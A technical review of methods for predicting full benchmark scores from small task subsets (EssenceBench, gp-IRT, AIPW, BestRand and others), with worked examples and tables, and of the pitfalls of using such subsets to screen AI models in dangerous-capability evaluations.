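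Choosing the tasks well may matter less than how their results are used to predict the full score. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They built each predictor on three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest, allowing 50 questions per new model. Gp-IRT reduced the average error by 30% compared with using the average score on a random subset as the prediction. A regression on the results of 50 randomly chosen questions reduced it by 37%. Fitting the same kind of regression to 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best one reduced it by 42%.

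So most of the gain came from learning how subset results relate to full scores, and an extensive search for good questions added only about 5 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the choice of questions mattered a bit more. With the same regression, their mRMR subsets had an error about 16% lower than the best of 10,000 random subsets. A coevolved predictor in the style of Šikulová and Sekanina optimizes only the choice of tasks and then takes a plain average. To find out whether evolution is worthwhile, an evaluator should therefore compare it with a random subset plus regression, which is much harder to beat than a random subset alone.

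### EssenceBench, an evolved subset

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* presents a method called EssenceBench. It takes a response matrix from the Open LLM Leaderboard and discards questions that closely resemble an earlier one in their wording or pattern of results. It then runs an evolutionary search over *masks*. A mask has one digit for each remaining question, which is 1 if the question belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Every mask has the same number of 1s.

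To score a mask, the program computes each model's score on the chosen questions and fits a smooth curve that converts subset scores into full scores. It then measures the root-mean-square error of the curve's predictions on a separate group of models. Masks with small errors become parents. A child inherits its entry for each question from one of two parents, chosen at random. The program then mutates a few entries and adds or removes questions at random until the subset has the right size.

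Suppose the subset size is three, one parent contains tasks 1, 2 and 5, and the other contains 2, 3 and 6. If the child takes its entries for tasks 1, 3 and 5 from the first parent and the rest from the second, it contains tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6. That is one too many, so the program drops one at random.

After each search, EssenceBench estimates how much every question contributed to the best subsets. It then forms three groups: questions that contributed a lot, questions that contributed little, and questions chosen at random. It searches each group again and continues with the one that gives the lowest error. The second and third groups are included so that the search can reconsider questions it overlooked. On GSM8K, with 50 questions and 1,000 generations per search, increasing the number of rounds from two to five reduced the error from 2.77 to 2.47 points.

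The table gives the main results, as root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Random, 50 questions | metabench, 50 | EssenceBench, 50 | Random, 100 questions | metabench, 100 | EssenceBench, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 2.43 | 1.67 |
| ARC | 3.15 | 2.74 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| HellaSwag | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 | 1.81 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
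| WinoGrande | 3.50 | 2.78 | 2.51 | 2.87 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| MMLU | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.83 |

EssenceBench had the lowest error in every comparison. On GSM8K, its error was 25% below the random subset's with 50 questions and 41% below with 100. The margins were smaller on HellaSwag, and on MMLU with 50 questions it nearly tied with metabench. The same paper also reports a second set of results, with 2.90 and 1.53 for GSM8K instead of 2.77 and 1.67, so differences of one or two tenths of a point mean little.

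The random subsets also did better than the formula predicts. For a model that solves half of the roughly 1,000 GSM8K questions, 50 random ones should give an error of nearly 7 points, but the error in the table is 3.69. The experimenters also fitted a curve for the random subsets, which corrects the common shift, and kept the subset with the lowest error. This makes the comparison fairer than one with a raw average. However, the curve uses only the total score on the subset, and the paper does not compare EssenceBench with the regression on individual questions that did so well for Zhang and colleagues.

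Poorly chosen questions can predict full scores less accurately than randomly chosen ones. One baseline selected questions by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. With 50 MMLU questions, its error was 8.0 points.

EssenceBench evolves subsets against a fixed set of models from a finished leaderboard. Schmidt and Lipson's method instead coevolves subsets with trainers, adding new trainers during the search to expose the current subset's weaknesses. EssenceBench's search therefore finds the questions that best summarise one set of past models, which resembles a single stage of coevolution with the trainers frozen.

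The tests were also easy in that the test models covered the same range of ability as the others. The experimenters had sorted the results by score into ten bands and taken a tenth of each for testing. It is also unclear whether they used the models behind the reported errors to guide the search. If they did, the errors are somewhat too low.

Following metabench, the experimenters removed questions whose results hardly varied between models. A task that no reference model has solved has the same result for every reference model, so this rule would delete it. That does little harm in a maths benchmark, but it would be risky in a dangerous-capability evaluation such as a suite of cyberattacks, where the unsolved tasks may be the ones that would reveal a dangerous new model.

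### How many reference models a subset needs

The Open LLM Leaderboard data used by Bowyer and colleagues include 448 models. Few developers or institutes will have run that many through an expensive suite. Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods with 15, 30 and 50 reference models. With 30 or 50, mRMR and regression gave the best results. With very few models, mRMR couldn't reliably identify the informative questions, and gp-IRT had the smallest errors because it spreads its questions broadly across the benchmark. Metabench needs so many models that it did poorly throughout. Regression's advantage also shrank as the number of reference models fell relative to the number of questions in the subset.

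Item response theory also has difficulties with small samples. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that its standard tools come from human testing, where thousands of people may take a test of modest length. AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may bunch together instead of forming a bell curve.

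Jiang and colleagues took realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six language-model benchmarks, simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, and compared four methods of estimating the difficulties and abilities. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and task difficulties when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. A dangerous-capability suite with 15 reference models, most of them from the same three companies, would probably have both too few models and abilities that do not follow a bell curve.

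*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from incomplete records, in which different models have answered different questions. It compares the content of the models' responses instead of relying only on whether they were right. The paper proves that this method needs no more questions than methods that use only the questions answered by both models being compared. It could help evaluators who have many partial runs and few complete ones, though the paper's experiments used ordinary benchmark suites.

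### Models stronger than the reference models

Safety evaluators are most interested in new models that are stronger than any they have tested. Bowyer and colleagues imitated this situation by using weaker models on the leaderboard to build the subsets, then testing the subsets only on the strongest 30% of models. The 30 reference models came from the bottom 70% in one version and from the bottom half in a harder one. Subsets again contained 10% of the questions. The next table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points and Kendall's tau for the ranking (1 is perfect).

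| Method | Error, similar models | Error, built on weaker 70% | Error, built on weaker 50% | Tau, similar models | Tau, weaker 70% | Tau, weaker 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.31 | 8.51 | 11.18 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
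| Random subset, plain average | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The best method for similar models became one of the worst. Its error rose almost sixfold, and it put about a quarter of all pairs of strong models in the wrong order. The error of the plain average of a random subset hardly changed, because that average's accuracy doesn't depend on any other model. The plain average beat every method except AIPW, which corrects the average of a random subset. Gp-IRT stayed far more accurate than the other structured methods. The difference between its error and the random subset's could be due to chance, but its rankings were clearly worse.

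No one has run this experiment on an evolved subset. The closest comparison in the table is the best of 10,000 random subsets, which, like an evolved subset, is selected for having the lowest error on reference models. Its collapse suggests that evolved subsets built in the same way may also predict poorly. But the regression may have caused much of the collapse, and an evolved subset used with a plain average might do better.

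Methods that use clustering instead of regression can also mispredict the full score. Suppose no reference model has solved 80 of the 200 tasks in a suite. Because all 80 have the same record of failures, a clustering method may group them together and use one task to represent them. If a new model can solve half of the 80, the predicted score will count either none or all of them as solved, an error of 20 percentage points in the full score.

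Item response theory also cannot give a single most likely ability for a model that solves every task in the subset, because a higher ability always fits the results slightly better. Extra assumptions can keep the estimate finite, but they then determine how strong the model appears.

Even in the ordinary tests, the mRMR method predicted scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using it on models significantly better or worse than the reference models. They don't report the direction of the errors in the harder experiment, but the predictions were most likely too low. The average size of the error was 10.5 points, close to the root-mean-square error of 11.4, so the errors were all of a similar size instead of scattering around zero. In a danger test, an error of that size and direction could give a model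 with a full score of 58% a predicted score of 47%, so it would fall below a 50% threshold and be missed.

Prediction error increased much less when testing on models from a new developer than when testing on stronger models. In another experiment, Bowyer and colleagues excluded a family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, from the reference set and tested on that family. The mRMR error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. Both the excluded families and the reference models covered a range of abilities.

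Changing how evaluators run the models can also affect how well a subset predicts. Bowyer and colleagues chose subsets of four coding benchmarks using the success rate of single attempts, then used them to predict the share of problems that models solve at least once in up to 64 attempts. More attempts make every problem easier, so a problem of medium difficulty in the single-attempt data may no longer be of medium difficulty. Anchor Points with a refitted regression did best in this test for subsets of 10% and 15%, ahead of mRMR. Safety evaluators often allow many attempts, so they would need reference results obtained in the same way.

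Zhang and colleagues had found the same weakness a year earlier. When they used weaker models as references to predict the scores of the best models, none of the established methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample. They concluded that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed". Prediction errors were smaller for new models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was more like those of the reference models, which helps to explain the weakness. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, they used only reference models with accuracy below 80%. Predictions remained good for new models below that level and got worse above it.

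### Correcting a random sample

Zhang and colleagues proposed AIPW as a partial remedy. The initials stand for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique from other areas of statistics. It keeps the random sample and uses the reference models only to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard:

1. Draw n of the N tasks at random and run the new model on them.
2. Use these results to fit a regression that predicts whether the new model solves a task from which reference models solved it.
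3. Apply the regression to all the tasks, including those the new model hasn't attempted.
4. Compare the average prediction for the untested tasks with that for the tested ones, and adjust the sample average by the difference.

If a is the new model's score on the tested tasks, b the average prediction for the untested tasks and c the average prediction for the tested ones, then

estimate = a + (N − n)/N × (b − c)

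Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 randomly chosen tasks from a suite of 200, so a is 40%. The regression predicts an average of 40% for those tasks and 34% for the other 180. The sample was apparently easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 40 + 0.9 × (34 − 40) = 34.6%.

If the reference models' results don't help predict the new model's, the regression predicts about the same result for every task, so b and c are about equal and the estimate is close to the plain average. Bad predictions therefore add limited error, whereas the other methods use the predictions themselves as the estimate.

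However, AIPW's gain over the plain average is small. In the experiment with the weaker half of the models, AIPW's error was 3.57 ± 0.17 points and the plain average's was 3.82 ± 0.27. These ranges overlap, so AIPW's advantage in that experiment is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage across their benchmarks, but it shrank as the gap in performance between the new models and the weaker old ones grew. For similar models, mRMR with regression was clearly better than AIPW.

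AIPW also requires tasks drawn at random. An evolutionary search selects tasks based on how past models behaved on them, so the correction doesn't apply to an evolved subset. An evaluator has to choose between an evolved subset, which is more accurate on familiar models, and random tasks with AIPW, which keep the error about the same on unfamiliar models.

### Choosing among random subsets

*Random Is Almost Enough?*, by Ling, Zhong and colleagues, proposes a method called BestRand. It draws a large pool of tasks, runs a few inexpensive "probe" models on the pool and calculates each probe's average score. It then draws many small random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' scores come closest to those averages. All new models are then tested on that subset.

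The probes resemble the trainers in a coevolved search, and matching their average scores resembles the search for the smallest error. However, BestRand has no crossover or mutation and draws all its candidates at random. It aims to discard the occasional draw that is much too easy or too hard, but it can only remove the part of the common shift that the probes detect. If the probes account for 75% of the variation in difficulty between tasks, the common shift can at best fall by half, from 6.9 points to about 3.4 in the earlier example.

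In tests on 70 benchmarks, BestRand's improvement over plain random subsets was modest but consistent. With 10% of the tasks, the average error fell from 3.17 to 2.67 points on 44 text benchmarks, and from 5.48 to 4.82 on 10 benchmarks of agent tasks, which are more like dangerous-capability suites. With only 2% of the tasks, the error on the agent benchmarks fell from 13.32 to 11.94. Some more elaborate methods did badly, including two versions of SparseEval, which trains a predictor on past results. Their average errors on the text benchmarks were 12 and 22 points with 10% of the tasks.

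Ling, Zhong and colleagues also tested models with higher or lower scores than the earlier ones, models from new families and models from later dates. Across these tests, BestRand reduced the error by an average of 21.8% compared with competing methods. Several of those methods are much less accurate than random sampling on stronger models, so that average doesn't show how much BestRand improves on random sampling. As with other reference models, if all of BestRand's probes fail the hardest tasks, their results can't show which of those tasks a stronger model would solve.

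In their survey, Ling and colleagues caution that models that are more capable or come from other families may succeed and fail on different tasks from their predecessors. A subset built on past results may then cover the benchmark less well and distinguish less sharply between models. After a large jump in performance, it may do no better than a random subset. They found no fraction of tasks that evaluators can safely leave out of every benchmark. They recommend testing every shortened benchmark on newly released models and updating it when its accuracy declines. Where the conditions for a method don't hold, they advise evaluators to draw a larger random sample, run the doubtful tasks directly, continue testing or withhold a verdict.

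## What makes dangerous-capability suites hard to shorten

Most of the accurate predictions described so far came from leaderboards on which hundreds of models had answered the same short questions. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have results for far fewer models, and they keep many of those results private. Their tasks can take an agent hours, and the result can change on a second attempt. Evaluators may also care less about a model's average score than about a few tasks that would be alarming for any model to solve.

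### Few models and private results

Building a subset requires a response matrix, a record of which tasks each model solved, and hardly any such data is public for cyberattacks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for published scores on four suites of hacking tasks, including CyberGym, and found them for only two of the models it surveyed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Those are total scores, which don't show which tasks each model solved. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, point out that task-level results are not public for many major agent benchmarks. Producing them is expensive even for harmless tasks. Running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 real software bugs, costs $350 to $500 on average, so running 20 reference models would cost up to $10,000.

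Developers also have good reasons to keep dangerous tasks secret. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, divides its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills, and private ones on workflows that lead directly to harmful agents. These workflows matter most for a capability threshold, and publishing them could help attackers. The tasks in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* are likewise "representative subsets of our full suite". Outsiders therefore can't check how well such a subset predicts the full score.

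With few reference models, chance patterns look like real ones. With 15 models, two unrelated tasks have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. A 200-task suite contains 19,900 pairs of tasks, so about a thousand pairs could look related by chance. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared ways of picking a few benchmarks to predict the rest, using eleven tables of public scores. The best methods outperformed the others wherever the data were good enough to estimate the correlations. One table covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks but had only a third of its scores filled in, and Smola calls it "estimation-limited" because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks.

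A clever method may gain little when it has data from only a few agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. It built each subset using eight of nine agents and predicted the full score of the ninth. A random subset with a balanced mix of difficulties was off by 5.08 percentage points on average. The best method reduced the error to 4.42 points, and a simple version of item response theory increased it to 8.08.

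The leading models' scores may also be too close to tell the models apart. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, only one percentage point separated the top five models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A subset with an error of three points could not rank these models, and they would cover almost no range of scores if used as reference models.

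### Random outcomes and elicitation

An agent that works through hundreds of steps may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the result of a single attempt depends partly on luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks. Its score from one attempt at each has a standard deviation of √(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points. Ten attempts at each task reduce that to 3.5 points, but they add up to 200 attempts. If the model also has an even chance on every task in a 200-task suite, one attempt at each gives the same standard deviation and covers ten times as many tasks. When outcomes are this random, repeated attempts use up much of what a subset saves.

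The response matrix also reflects luck, and a search over many subsets will favour tasks whose chance outcomes happened to match the reference models' full scores. Repeated attempts help, but the evaluator then has to decide what counts as success. For one benchmark with several attempts per task, Ge and colleagues recorded a success in their main analysis if at least half of the attempts succeeded. This rule is reasonable for measuring typical performance, but it would record a hack that works one time in five as a failure, even though an attacker could try again.

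Results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. A row of the matrix really belongs to a model together with its harness, its token budget and its instructions. Ge and colleagues tried to separate the first two by treating an agent's ability as the sum of a model's ability θₘ and a harness's ability θₛ. The chance of solving a task of difficulty β is then

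1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − β)))

Ge and colleagues tested this on new pairings of models and harnesses that had each appeared in other pairings. The predictions had an AUC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 for predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. An evaluator may therefore be able to adjust for a change of harness, but the method can't make predictions for a model that has no results yet, such as a new frontier model. Ge and colleagues also warn that the simple sum may stop working as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

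Refusals cause a different problem. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers and found that filters outside the model silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. A matrix that records these missing answers as failures would make a capable model look incapable. A subset built on that matrix would partly predict which requests the filters block, and the filters could change overnight without any change in the model.

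### Studies with human participants

Some components of a dangerous-capability evaluation don't produce a row of successes and failures. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations, which are uplift trials where novices attempt a core sequence of steps in an attack. The result is a difference between two groups of participants. Each step depends on the one before, so an evaluator can't drop steps at random and would have to save by recruiting fewer people.

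The virus-building trial by Hong and colleagues had little room for fewer participants. Only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the core steps. With half as many participants, the comparison would depend on about two or three such people in each group.

Quick tests could still predict the outcome of such a trial if many models had results for both, but the trials are too slow to run on many models. Different kinds of danger test also agree only moderately with each other. Jin and colleagues measured how much hazardous knowledge each of 12 models had, how well its safeguards resisted repeated attempts to get round them, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so one measure accounted for at most about a third of the variation in another.

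### When the danger lies in a few tasks

Suppose that only 5 of the 200 tasks in an invented suite would show that a model is dangerous, and that the evaluator draws 20 tasks at random. The chance that the first of the five is outside the subset is 180/200. If it is, 179 of the 199 remaining tasks are also outside the subset, so the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

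180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 = 0.587

or 59%. With 50 tasks it is still 23%, and she would have to draw 90 to bring it below 5%. Even then, the subset might contain only one of the five, and the model might fail that one and solve the other four.

Even a perfect prediction of the full score would not show whether a model can solve the five dangerous tasks. Suppose one model solves 60 of the harmless tasks and none of the five, and another solves 55 harmless tasks and all five. Both have a full score of 30%, and the error formula for coevolved predictors cannot distinguish them because it compares only averages. A rising average also needn't mean greater danger. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, in Amazon's tests on CyBench, a set of practical hacking challenges, the model's strong improvement was concentrated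 in the challenges classed as easy or very easy.

If experts can name the decisive tasks in advance, the evaluator should run all five and report them separately, leaving 15 places for tasks that predict the average. This adds little running time unless the decisive tasks are also the longest, which is likely for cyberattacks. It works less well if experts disagree about which tasks matter, or if the danger comes from an unexpected combination of skills. A search could also aim to predict the number of decisive tasks solved instead of the average. But if no reference model has solved any of them, every subset correctly predicts zero, so the search has no basis for choosing between subsets.

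### Tasks that every past model failed

A task that no reference model has solved appears in the matrix as a column of zeros, and nearly every method for choosing tasks treats it as useless. It has no correlation with the full score, so regression gives it no weight. Item response theory can show that the task is hard but not how hard, since any greater difficulty fits the zeros at least as well. Adaptive testing uses the model's earlier results to pick each task, favoring those with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. That value is 0.25 for a task with an even chance and about 0.02 for one with a 2% chance, so the harder task is rated about a thirteenth as informative.

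A coevolved subset scored by a plain average may include some unsolved tasks, because leaving them all out would make every trainer's score too high. But replacing one unsolved task with another changes no trainer's score, so the search has no basis for favoring the ones the next model is likely to solve. In the earlier six-task example, no model before Model E had solved task 6, so a subset-builder who deleted it would have removed the only task in the suite that showed E doing something new.

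Some tasks are unsolved because they are broken, and these are not worth keeping. An evaluator can find them by checking whether a human expert has a working solution. She can also use the content of the sound tasks, instead of past results, to estimate which are closest to being solved. Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem description, the surrounding code, the tests and the correct solution. On held-out tasks, the AUC was 0.84 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.79 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 when they used only each agent's average success rate. When they left entire benchmarks out of the training data, the AUC on those benchmarks fell to between 0.67 and 0.74. This is enough to roughly rank a reserve of unsolved tasks, though they did not test the predictor specifically on tasks that every agent had failed.

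Tasks at the easy end also lose their value, because current models may all solve a task that separated last year's models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford warning that tests meant to stay challenging for years are saturating in months.

### Evidence from agent benchmarks

Huang's replays of finished benchmark runs are useful here because they used long agent tasks. He revealed the results in random order, 500 times for each pair of systems on three of the four benchmarks and 2,000 times on the fourth. At each stage he resampled the revealed results and gave a verdict only if at most 5% of the resamples gave the opposite result. He also required a proportionate number of tasks from every group, such as each software project. The table shows the share of tasks needed to decide whether one system beats another at all, by more than 5 points,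 or by more than 10.

| Benchmark | Systems | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 18 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 4 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 13 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 24 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts rare, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Reporting only the error rate would have made a nearly useless test look excellent.

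Huang also tried running the cheapest tasks first on tau-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the total cost, but never covered the benchmark's three domains in the right proportions. In four of the five cases where one system led by more than 5 points, the partial run did not detect the lead. Safety testers could easily make the same mistake, because the longest cyber tasks cost the most and are often the most worrying ones for a model to solve.

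Ge and colleagues tested adaptive selection on 30 combinations of model and harness. They started from the ability predicted by their formula, then chose each task to be as informative as possible. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, the estimate was about as accurate as one based on ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, random selection was as accurate as adaptive selection. Careful selection may therefore be most useful when tasks are so expensive that an evaluator can run only a few, provided that she already has results for the model and the harness in other combinations.

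Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks without running them. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Where the data were complete, two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores. Predicting a model's other scores from five benchmarks gave a median error of 3.93 points.

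That figure is too optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table they tested on and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. A stricter test covered 27 models and used only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But the known scores again counted as having no error, and some models had little more than twenty scores in all. Predictions were worse for models with no close match in the table. They also trained a second predictor to estimate which predictions were reliable. The fifth of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points, so an evaluator could skip those tests with some confidence and run the tests whose predictions were less reliable.

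### How well general ability predicts dangerous ability

The best reason for optimism about short tests is that more capable models also tend to be better at dangerous tasks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, rise strongly with general capability. The AI Security Institute has since reported rapid gains on its cyber, autonomy, chemistry and biology tasks, and Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge rose within every family of models they tested. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use tests of mathematical, scientific and general reasoning as a guide to high-risk domains. It adds that they may start with subsets of larger benchmarks and run the full test if a model comes close to an area of concern.

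General results can also help when little else is known about a model. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for predicting which of two recent systems would score higher on a benchmark. Predictions based on published scores from other benchmarks were correct for 83% of pairs, more than with any other method.

Even a fairly strong correlation can leave a wide margin of error. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between coding scores on SWE-bench Verified and science scores on GPQA Diamond across 34 models. The fitted line predicts a science score of 0.513 times the coding score plus 46.4, with a 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points. A model that solves 80% of the coding tasks should therefore score about 87% in science, but the interval runs from 71% to the maximum of 100%. When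 Amin predicted each developer's science scores from the other developers' models, the average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Neither test measures a dangerous capability, but there is no obvious reason to expect a general score to predict bioweapons skills more precisely than a coding score predicts science scores.

The link between general ability and dangerous-capability scores is probably stronger in some domains than in others, and few figures have been published for particular dangers. The link seems strong for hazardous knowledge but is less certain for cyber skills. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, CyberGym scores depended on general ability but also heavily on a second factor, in the same direction as web search and competition maths and in the opposite direction from many coding tests. An ordinary coding benchmark may therefore predict hacking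 ability less well than it appears to. General ability is almost no guide to a model's willingness to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety.

Specialized training can make a general test overestimate or underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a method that removes hazardous knowledge, lowering WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability. A general test would overestimate the danger of such a model. A model with extra training in biology could have ordinary general scores but unusual skill in that domain, which an evaluator relying on the general test would miss.

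Such models are no longer rare. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have launched products built for the life sciences. A database from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, and their most common starting point is a family of protein language models. These work on protein sequences, so a general-knowledge exam can't rank them.

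### What the full suite leaves out

Every method discussed so far aims to predict the result of the full suite, which is only an estimate of danger. NTI (2026), introducing a working group on biological evaluations, states that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. Models can also do well on written tests without helping much in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory, and Hong's trial found no significant benefit for novices.

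The marking can be wrong as well. Jin and colleagues used a language model to mark most of their tests and asked three experts to check a sample. The model ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but its marks were 23.8 points out of 100 higher for resistance to misuse, which makes the tested models look safer, and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness, which makes them look more dangerous. A subset that predicted these marks to within two points would still be about 20 points away from the experts' marks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say of their own method that a poorly constructed benchmark "is faithfully predicted as such".

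An accurate subset could give evaluators too much confidence in a suite that needs replacing. It could also free up money and expert time for better tests, but only if evaluators use them that way. Even the best current evaluations may not establish whether a model is dangerous. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A subset that predicted all of those test results would have left Anthropic with the same doubt.

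## Using a subset to decide which models get the full suite

Evaluators could also use a subset to decide which models receive the full suite. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all written similar two-stage schemes, although in these experts choose the tests rather than evolve them. Letting a model skip the full suite is safe only if the assumptions behind the decision hold, and some of those are hard to check.

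### The argument for skipping the full suite

In a danger test, a model passes the screen by scoring below a set passing score. An evaluator who then skips the full suite is relying on five premises:

1. The subset accurately predicted the full scores of past models.
2. The new model resembles those models.
3. The full suite measures the danger.
4. The passing score is far enough below the capability threshold to allow for errors in the prediction.
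5. Nobody chose or trained the model for its subset score.

If all five are true, the model is very probably below the threshold, and a full run is unlikely to change the evaluator's decision. If any is false, the model may still be harmless, but the evaluator no longer has a reason to skip the full suite and should normally run it.

Past accuracy is the easiest premise to check, because the evaluator can test the subset on reference models she didn't use to build it. If it predicts their results poorly, she finds out before relying on it for a new model.

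She can't check resemblance in the same way, because the best evidence would be the full score she hopes to avoid measuring. But she can look for warning signs, such as a new training method, much more computing power or extra training in biology. Errors can be several times larger for models stronger than the reference models, and the predictions for them are probably too low. An unusual model may also look harmless on the subset, as Model E did in the six-task example by scoring 0 on {2, 5}.

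If the full suite doesn't measure the danger, skipping it does less harm, because a full run would have given the same false reassurance. But a long test can reveal things that don't appear in its score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the company's Astra model had to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which a predicted score would not have revealed.

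The margin matters because a model just above the threshold can easily score just below it on the subset. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's full-suite score is 52%, and the subset's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If models that score below 50% on the subset skip the full suite, this model has a 34% chance of skipping it. Lowering the cutoff to 45% reduces that chance to 8%, and lowering it to 40% reduces it to less than 1%. But if the subset scores strong models 10 points too low on average, which is close to the average error in Bowyer and colleagues' hardest test, the chance is 34% even with the 40% cutoff.

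If a developer chooses a model for its low subset score, the subset's past accuracy is no longer a good guide to how well it predicts that model's full-suite result, because models that the subset underrates are more likely to be chosen.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the passing score

A screen's sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that get the full suite. Its specificity is the share of models below the threshold that skip it.

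An evaluator might have 200 candidate models, perhaps modified versions of openly available ones, of which 10 are above the threshold. If her screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, it catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and misses one. It also flags 38 of the other 190 as false alarms. She therefore runs the full suite on 47 models instead of 200, which saves 153 full runs. If the subset uses a tenth of the resources of the full suite, screening all 200 models uses as much as 20 full runs, so the net saving is 133 full runs.

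Only 9 of the 47 flagged models are above the threshold, so a flag is a reason to run the full suite but doesn't establish that a model is above the threshold. Of the 153 models that pass, one (0.7%) is above the threshold, compared with 5% of all candidates.

A screen is less useful when dangerous models are common. If 100 of the 200 models were above the threshold, the same screen would miss 10 of them and save only 90 full runs, so one in nine of the models it cleared would be dangerous. Screening therefore suits a large pool of mostly weak models better than a developer's few flagship models, which are the most likely to be above a threshold.

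Lowering the passing score catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to the full suite. Suppose the subset scores of the 10 dangerous models average 58%, those of the other 190 average 36.5%, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A passing score of 45% then gives the screen described above.

| Passing score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Full runs needed | Full runs saved | Missed models, on average |
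|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 91% | 25 | 175 | 2.1 |
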